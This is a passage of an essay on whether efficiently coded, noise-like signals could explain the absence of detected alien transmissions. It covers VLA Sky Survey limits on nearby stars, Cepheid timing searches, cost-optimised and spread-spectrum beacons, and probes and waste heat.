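Unlike a tone, such a glow fills the band, so a small drift in frequency makes no difference and telescopes can add up observations over a very long time. Garrett calculates that a worldwide network of dishes including the full Square Kilometre Array, under construction in Australia and South Africa, could detect the larger civilisation from 100 parsecs (326 light years) with about 1,000 hours of data. By the same calculation, the Earth's present leakage would be detectable from about 10 light years, a distance that includes only the nearest few stars.

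Garrett's tests for an artificial source do not depend on repetition or on any code. The source should be tiny, which rules out ordinary star-forming galaxies. It should move across the sky with a nearby star, which a distant galaxy would not do. It should twinkle, because gas between the stars disturbs radio waves from very small sources. The combined signal from millions of unrelated transmitters should have almost no polarisation, whereas some natural bursts from stars and planets are strongly polarised. The signal's strength might also rise and fall with the planet's day.

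The spectrum should have gaps and sharp edges where regulators divide up the frequencies or the planet's air absorbs them. None of these properties alone would prove that a signal is artificial, and all of them are extrapolated from the Earth. But compression doesn't hide any of them, and a civilisation would have to hide them all for its signals to look natural.

### A search of 210,191 stars

In November 2026 Croft published a search for excess radio power from nearby stars, using general-purpose images made by other astronomers. The images came from the VLA Sky Survey, which uses the Very Large Array in New Mexico to map the sky north of declination −40° at 2 to 4 gigahertz. Since 2017 the survey has observed each part of that area three or four times, for a few seconds each time. Croft checked whether any of 210,191 ordinary stars within 100 parsecs were brighter at these frequencies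 than natural processes could make them.

Comparing the stars' positions with the survey's first catalogue gave 51 secure matches, where chance would give about 1.5. Fifty were known types of natural emitter, such as flare stars and close binaries, and all but one of the fifty had an X-ray counterpart. The remaining match was a small red star that had moved more than an arcsecond away from the radio source by 2024, so the source is probably a background galaxy. Croft then measured the brightness at nearly every star's position in every image, whether or not the catalogue listed anything there, and made 161 more detections.

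It was hard to decide which detections could be transmitters, because magnetic activity makes many stars emit radio waves. G 133-48, a red dwarf 24 parsecs away, steadily emits about 46 million watts per hertz, a hundred times Garrett's figure for an advanced planet. The star spins once every five hours and probably has a companion, so magnetic activity is the natural explanation. But Croft notes that its radio brightness alone doesn't distinguish it from a transmitter of the same power.

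He therefore counted detections at any brightness only for 32,985 apparently single stars that showed no sign of strong activity, most of them somewhat like the Sun. For red dwarfs and probable binaries, which make up most of the sample, he counted only sources brighter than 10 billion watts per hertz, a level almost no natural flare reaches. One star passed the test for steady emission, where he expected 1.3 by chance. Three passed in at least one set of images, where he expected 1.9. None of these stars was a convincing candidate.

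The resulting limits are firm, but they rule out only powerful transmitters. For a typical star, the survey would have detected a steady source of 400 million watts per hertz, a million times the Earth's leakage. Fewer than about one in 6,700 of the quiet, single stars can have a steady transmitter above a billion watts per hertz. Barnard's star, six light years away, is the only one for which the limit falls below Garrett's figure for an advanced planet. The survey could have detected the Earth from about a quarter of a light year away, or 16,300 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, but the nearest star is sixteen times as far away.

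Croft's limits apply to any code, however well compressed, if the signal spreads over many of the survey's 2-megahertz channels. The survey's software would probably have removed a strong signal in only one or two channels as interference before the images were made. Narrowband searches miss wide signals but can detect much weaker narrow ones. For a star 50 parsecs away, the narrowband Breakthrough Listen survey could detect a tone with about 1/46,000 of the power that Croft's search needs.

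### Messages in the timing of stars

A search that used no radio telescope illustrates the same distinction between pattern and power. In *Listening to the Standard Candles*, Guillochon (2026) looked for messages in stars that swell and shrink regularly, including the Cepheids that astronomers use to measure distances. Learned and colleagues had suggested in 2008 that a civilisation could trigger such a star's pulses slightly early with a beam of neutrinos, particles that can penetrate a star. An early pulse would stand for a 1 and an ordinary pulse for a 0. Each early pulse would also bring forward all the pulses after it, so the message would be in the intervals between pulses.

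Guillochon measured the timing in 97,725 light curves (records of brightness over time) from 77,596 stars. His software looked for repeating sequences, steps of just two sizes, and matches with sequences such as the prime numbers or the digits of π. It flagged 38,230 light curves, of which 6,823 remained unexplained after tests for faults in the analysis and for known behaviour of stars. For all but eight of these, the data were too sparse to time individual pulses and only some of the tests applied. Unexplained cases were five to nine times as common in the type of star most prone to the Blazhko effect, a natural slow modulation.

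Guillochon found that none of the apparent matches with known sequences was significant once he allowed for the number of stars, and he concluded that he had found no beacon. In an early run, the real list of sequences matched 98 stars, the same list with every bit flipped matched 91, and the list written backwards matched 99.

Artificial codes planted in real light curves showed what the search could have found. It performed best on data from the TESS space telescope for RR Lyrae stars, which pulsate about twice a day. It flagged half of the codes in that data when each 1 in the code brought a pulse forward by about two to three minutes. In Guillochon's model, shifting the pulses that much takes 39 to 66 per cent of the star's light, even with perfectly efficient equipment. The search could not decode any of the messages planted in light curves from ground-based surveys, which made up 82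 per cent of the total.

Guillochon is explicit that the result limits only beacons. Every pattern his software tests for is a form of redundancy, which a compressed message would lack. If the sender could also vary the size of each step freely, the most efficient steps would follow a bell curve, and the star's timing would wander at random, as these stars' timing does anyway. (With a fixed largest step, a few distinct sizes would be more efficient, but the order of the steps would still look random.)

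Guillochon writes in his abstract that such a message could pass all of his tests in stars that he cannot single out, but the body of the paper gives an exception. Shifting pulses by two or three minutes would multiply the timing scatter of a quiet RR Lyrae star, normally 20–40 seconds, by about two to five, even if the sequence were perfectly random. Comparing the star's scatter with that of similar stars would then reveal it as an outlier, though Guillochon has not yet made that comparison. Much smaller shifts would require far less of the star's light and would be hidden by its natural irregularity.

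## Would noise-like signals explain the silence?

A civilisation that wants strangers to find it can make its signal easy to recognise, so efficient coding can't explain why we have found no beacons. The simplest beacon is a steady tone. *A New Class of SETI Beacons That Contain Information* (Harp, Ackermann and colleagues, 2012) counts such a tone as carrying a single bit of information, which is that somebody is there. The tone's narrow range of frequencies marks it as artificial. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) describes searches with channels hundreds of times narrower than any natural signal.

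Compression therefore matters only for senders who don't care whether strangers notice them. If we find no beacons, either nobody builds them or we have missed them for some reason other than compression, and cost is the most obvious explanation.

### What a cheap beacon would look like

Benford, Benford and Benford (2008), in *Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons*, worked out what a thrifty civilisation would build at Earth's prices. At a given frequency, the brightness of a beacon depends on the transmitter's power P multiplied by the antenna's area A, so the builder can trade one for the other. If the antenna costs a dollars per square metre and the transmitter costs p dollars per watt, the total is

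C = aA + pP

For a fixed product of A and P, this total is lowest when the two terms are equal, so the builder should spend half the money on the antenna and half on power.

Benford and colleagues measure a beacon's brightness by the power it would need to look equally bright if it radiated in every direction. They want at least 10¹⁷ watts by this measure, about 10,000 times the figure for the Arecibo telescope's transmitter. At 1 gigahertz, with antennas at $1,000 per square metre and power at $3 per watt, the cheapest design costs $4.1 billion. Its actual power is 0.69 gigawatts, and its antenna array is 1.6 kilometres wide. Short pulses are much cheaper per watt because equipment can briefly withstand very high voltages. A pulsed beacon a thousand times brighter would cost $13 billion, and they estimate its range at about 19,000 light years if the receiving array is as big as the transmitting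 one.

These beacons send regular pulses, so they would not look like noise, but they would not look like a pure tone either, because high-power microwave devices spread their output over about a megahertz. The main difficulty for a searcher is timing. The beam of the $4.1 billion beacon is only 50 arcseconds wide, so it has to sweep the sky. If it covers the tenth of the sky around the plane of the Galaxy once a year, each star receives 1.2 seconds of signal a year. Benford and colleagues know of no search that would have been likely to catch it.

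Astronomers who detected such a signal would probably have dismissed it. Harp and colleagues classify a signal as human unless it persists for days or weeks, and they detect thousands of signals every day that don't repeat. One was a ten-second tone more than 300 standard deviations above the noise. It seemed to come from a potentially habitable star about 100 light years away, and its frequency was very close to π times that of hydrogen's radio line, which some searchers consider a natural choice for a beacon. Harp and colleagues looked for it again for two weeks, found nothing and gave up. The tone was probably interference, but a beacon that transmitted once a year would have produced the same observations.

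So thrift may explain why we have missed beacons, but only because the flashes are rare. The coding has nothing to do with it.

### Beacons that resemble noise

A sender might also make a beacon resemble noise on purpose. Messerschmitt argued for this in *Interstellar Communication: The Case for Spread Spectrum* (2011). Spread spectrum means using far more bandwidth than the message needs, as many wireless systems on Earth do.

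His reasoning starts with matched filtering, in which a receiver that knows the waveform adds up the signal in step with it. The signal's bandwidth does not affect how well such a receiver detects it against natural noise, so natural noise is no reason for the sender to prefer a tone. Interference from the receiver's own technology is a reason to prefer a burst that looks like white noise, because interference of any kind is very unlikely to resemble it. An interfering tone at the same frequency as a tone beacon would pass straight through the filter. With the noise-like burst, the filter lets through on average only 1/BT of the interfering energy in the band during the burst, where B is the bandwidth and T the duration, which is a millionth for a one-second burst one megahertz wide.

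The sender can't know what kind of interference will affect a distant receiver, and a noise-like burst protects against all kinds. Messerschmitt argues that engineers on both sides will reach this conclusion if they start from the same problem, so they can coordinate without prior contact.

The receiver still has to guess the exact sequence. Messerschmitt suggests an obvious one, such as the binary digits of π. These digits pass ordinary tests of randomness, but a short program can generate them. The burst is therefore highly compressible, unlike a message that has already been compressed, although the two would look alike in telescope data. A Galaxy full of such bursts would seem silent to anyone who searched only for tones, which weakens the assumption that every beacon would be conspicuous.

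But it is a strange way to address beginners, because a receiver who guesses the wrong number finds nothing. Even with the right number, the receiver has to try many start times, symbol rates, accelerations and amounts of interstellar smearing. Garrett considers a large search over the many waveforms a sender might use too demanding for present computers. The sender would protect receivers from interference but risk that none of them detect the signal.

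Harp and colleagues propose a beacon that doesn't require a guess. The sender transmits a wideband message and adds a second copy on the same frequencies less than a second later. Autocorrelation then reveals the delay between the copies. In their simulation, the repetition produced a clear spike even though the message was random noise. The message can be as long as the sender likes (they suggest the complete works of Shakespeare) and never has to start again.

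This method has drawbacks. The two copies cancel at regularly spaced frequencies, so the sender has to avoid those frequencies or make one copy weaker. Searching for such a signal takes about twice as much computing as searching for a tone. The larger drawback is that autocorrelation has poor sensitivity. Its signal-to-noise ratio grows only with the square root of the number of samples, while for a tone the ratio grows in proportion to the number, at least for the first second or so.

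A sender with plenty of power could accept that loss and send a dense, compressed message in a signal that strangers could still recognise as artificial. Wanting to send a lot of information is therefore no reason to make a beacon unrecognisable. Beacons of this recognisable kind could easily exist undetected, but only because astronomers have done so little autocorrelation.

### A neighbour with power to spare

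Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, doubts that nearby senders would be short of power. An old civilisation would have studied its neighbours with large space telescopes and would know where to aim. Zuckerman counts about 200,000 old, single, roughly Sun-like stars within 200 parsecs (650 light years). If 30 per cent have a potentially habitable planet, a tenth of those planets have life, and a tenth of those with life have both land and oceans, 600 targets remain, though both one-tenth figures are guesses.

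The sender gives each target its own 60-megawatt transmitter, which a solar collector 200 metres square could power while orbiting close to the star. The beam is just wide enough to cover the Earth's orbit. If the signal is a few hertz wide, it reaches us at about 10¹⁰ janskys (radio astronomy's unit of brightness per hertz). Averaged over a 2-megahertz channel, it would still be about 10,000 janskys, ten times as bright as the Crab Nebula, one of the brightest radio sources in the sky. The VLA Sky Survey can detect sources as faint as about a thousandth of a jansky.

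Zuckerman concludes that narrow channels are unnecessary and that astronomers could not overlook such a signal in an ordinary radio survey. This is too confident for a signal a few hertz wide because, as Croft pointed out, the survey's software would probably have removed it as interference. The conclusion holds up better for a wide signal. Spread over the survey's full 2 gigahertz, the same power would arrive at about 10 janskys. Old Sun-like stars don't normally show up in radio surveys, so a signal from the position of one would be noticed even if its code looked like noise.

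The antenna is a bigger problem than the power. At 10 gigahertz, so tight a beam requires an array about 1,000 kilometres across. At the prices that Benford and colleagues use, a filled array of that size would cost nearly $800 trillion, while the 60-megawatt transmitter would cost $180 million. That is a very long way from spending half on each. But the design has brightness to spare. An array 10 kilometres wide would cost about $80 billion and deliver a signal 10,000 times fainter, which a survey as sensitive as the VLA's could just detect even if the signal filled the whole band. (Infrared beams would need much smaller transmitters.)

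Zuckerman argues that a lack of detections would be evidence only against civilisations doing their "technological best" to make contact, and existing radio surveys cover too little of the spectrum to rule out even those. If complete surveys of all 200,000 stars found nothing, he would put the number of such civilisations in the Galaxy below about 100,000.

### Overhearing other people's traffic

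Efficient coding is a much better explanation for our failure to detect leakage and private messages than for our failure to detect beacons, because senders of leakage and private messages gain nothing from being recognisable. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) argues that if a civilisation replaces its powerful stations with weak digital devices as quickly as the Earth has, it is easy to overhear only briefly.

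He models a civilisation's technology as growing exponentially. We can detect it only between a lower level, at which its signals become strong enough, and an upper level, at which it has moved on to something we can't recognise. The time between the two is

τ = (1/α) ln(Kmax/Kmin)

where α is the growth rate and Kmax/Kmin is the ratio of the two levels. Garrett takes the ratio to be a million, which is about twenty doublings. A civilisation whose technology doubles every 100 years is therefore detectable for about 2,000 years, and one that doubles every five years for about 100. He expects artificial intelligence to cut the doubling time to a year or less, which leaves about 20 years. With optimistic assumptions about how often life and technology arise, a window of 100 to 200 years means that only one or two civilisations in the Galaxy are detectable at any time.

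The ratio of a million is a guess, but it doesn't matter much, because a ratio of 10¹⁵ would only lengthen the window to fifty doublings. The assumption that the upper level is fixed is harder to defend, because our ability to recognise unfamiliar signals also improves. Garrett later proposed searching for the combined emission of a planet's transmitters, which would raise the upper level.

Garrett's model also makes an exception for beacons. A beacon can keep running for thousands of years after its builders have changed their own equipment, and better technology might produce better beacons. He says "we might expect to have already detected" such long-lived relics.

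Low power explains much of our failure to detect leakage, whether or not the signals look like noise. Webb estimates in *Where Is Everybody?* that even a telescope the size of Arecibo would struggle to pick up the Earth's broadcasts much beyond the orbit of Pluto. Messages between stars are stronger but tightly beamed, so nearly all of them would miss us. Compression matters only for the few that hit the Earth and are strong enough to detect.

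### Webb's "just-so" story

The 2015 edition of Webb's book lists 75 solutions, up from 50 in 2002. Solution 34 is "They Are Calling but We Don't Recognize the Signal". It follows an entry on the idea that aliens might develop a different mathematics, and Webb begins it by asking whether we would recognise signals from people whose mathematics was millions of years ahead of ours.

Webb argues that aliens who wanted us to recognize their signal could easily arrange it, for example by sending pulses that count out the prime numbers. Understanding the message might be much harder. His example is the Voynich Manuscript, an illustrated book on fifteenth-century vellum in a script that nobody has deciphered, which may be a hoax. If we can't read a book by another human being, we may well fail with a message from aliens. But Webb points out that even an unreadable message would show that we are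 not alone, so the Fermi paradox could be explained by our failure to notice a message, but not by our failure to decipher one.

Webb states the black-body theorem without the restrictions that apply to distant transmitters. He then describes a scenario, proposed by others, in which the civilisations of the Galaxy long ago accepted that travel between the stars was impractical. They made contact by electromagnetic signals and eventually agreed to code their messages with maximum efficiency. They lost interest in younger civilisations such as ours, and the Galaxy filled with what looks to us like black-body radiation. Webb allows that this might have happened, but calls it a "just-so" story that makes no testable prediction.

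His verdict is fair to the scenario as he tells it. Efficiency explains only the coding. He separately assumes that the aliens decide to stay at home and lose interest in newcomers, and those assumptions mostly explain why we have seen no ships or beacons.

The criticism that the idea is untestable is too harsh if the idea specifies how strong the transmissions are and where they come from. Astronomers can then look for unexplained radio power from nearby stars, as Croft did. The idea becomes untestable only if the signals also imitate natural sources in every other respect, and efficiency gives senders no reason to do that.

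### Must everyone behave alike?

Webb objects more generally that solutions in which aliens choose not to talk require "an unlikely uniformity of motive". If the Galaxy contains a million civilisations, some may well be uninterested in contact, but the explanation works only if all of them are. Even if 99.9 per cent kept quiet, a thousand would not. The same problem arises within each civilisation, where a single wealthy group might decide to build a beacon.

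The best reply is that aliens would be under pressure to use energy efficiently whatever their motives, because they all face the same physics and sending a message with fewer joules leaves more for other uses. Engineers on Earth adopted digital compression for reasons unrelated to their views on extraterrestrials. Messerschmitt similarly expects strangers to arrive at compatible designs by solving the same optimisation problem. This makes the compression argument considerably stronger than explanations based on fear or boredom, which have to assume something about alien psychology.

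Efficiency can explain why private traffic would look like noise, but it doesn't push every sender towards noise-like signals. Rare bursts can approach the same minimum energy per bit if bandwidth is plentiful, and they are much easier to notice. A radar signal has no message to compress. For a beacon, efficiency means reaching the most strangers for the least money, which led Benford and colleagues to expect bright, regular pulses.

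Efficiency may even favour abandoning radio. Webb describes a calculation that Christopher Rose and Gregory Wright published in 2004, comparing the energy needed to broadcast a message with the energy needed to write it on a small piece of matter and launch it into space. Beyond a certain distance, which is never very large by astronomical standards, writing always takes less energy per bit, in some cases by a factor of up to 10²⁴. It would still take far less energy if each gram of message needed ten tonnes of shielding and fuel. Parcels are slow, so a sender in a hurry would still use radio, but one who cared only about energy would send parcels instead of noise-like radio signals.

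To explain the lack of beacons, the argument still needs every civilisation to refrain from building one, since a single beacon could break the silence. Cost might deter them all. Webb reckons that a beacon shining in all directions, and detectable with a small antenna 100 light years away, would take more power than all the world's generating stations can produce, so perhaps everyone listens and nobody transmits. He isn't convinced, because a much richer civilisation might easily afford a beacon that would ruin us.

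### Probes, visitors and waste heat

Even if noise-like signals fully explained why we have detected no transmissions, they would not explain why we have found no alien probes. Zuckerman estimates that about two million old, single, Sun-like stars have passed within 100 light years of the Earth in the past two billion years. Throughout that time the Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen, which a large telescope could have detected from that distance. A probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light would have arrived within 10,000 years. Zuckerman infers from the absence of probes that none of those stars had a curious, communicative civilisation, and that the Galaxy contains fewer than about 10,000 such civilisations.

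That inference meets the same objection as Hart's and Tipler's, that hardly anyone has searched for probes. Zuckerman also assumes that a probe would stay in Earth orbit.

Coding does not affect waste heat either. A civilisation that captured most of its star's light, perhaps with a swarm of collectors, would have to release nearly all that energy as heat, and the swarm would glow in the infrared. Garrett expects such structures to last for millions of years, long after their builders have changed how they communicate. Better codes would reduce the energy used for messages, but the energy saved would still end up as heat, whatever else it was used for.
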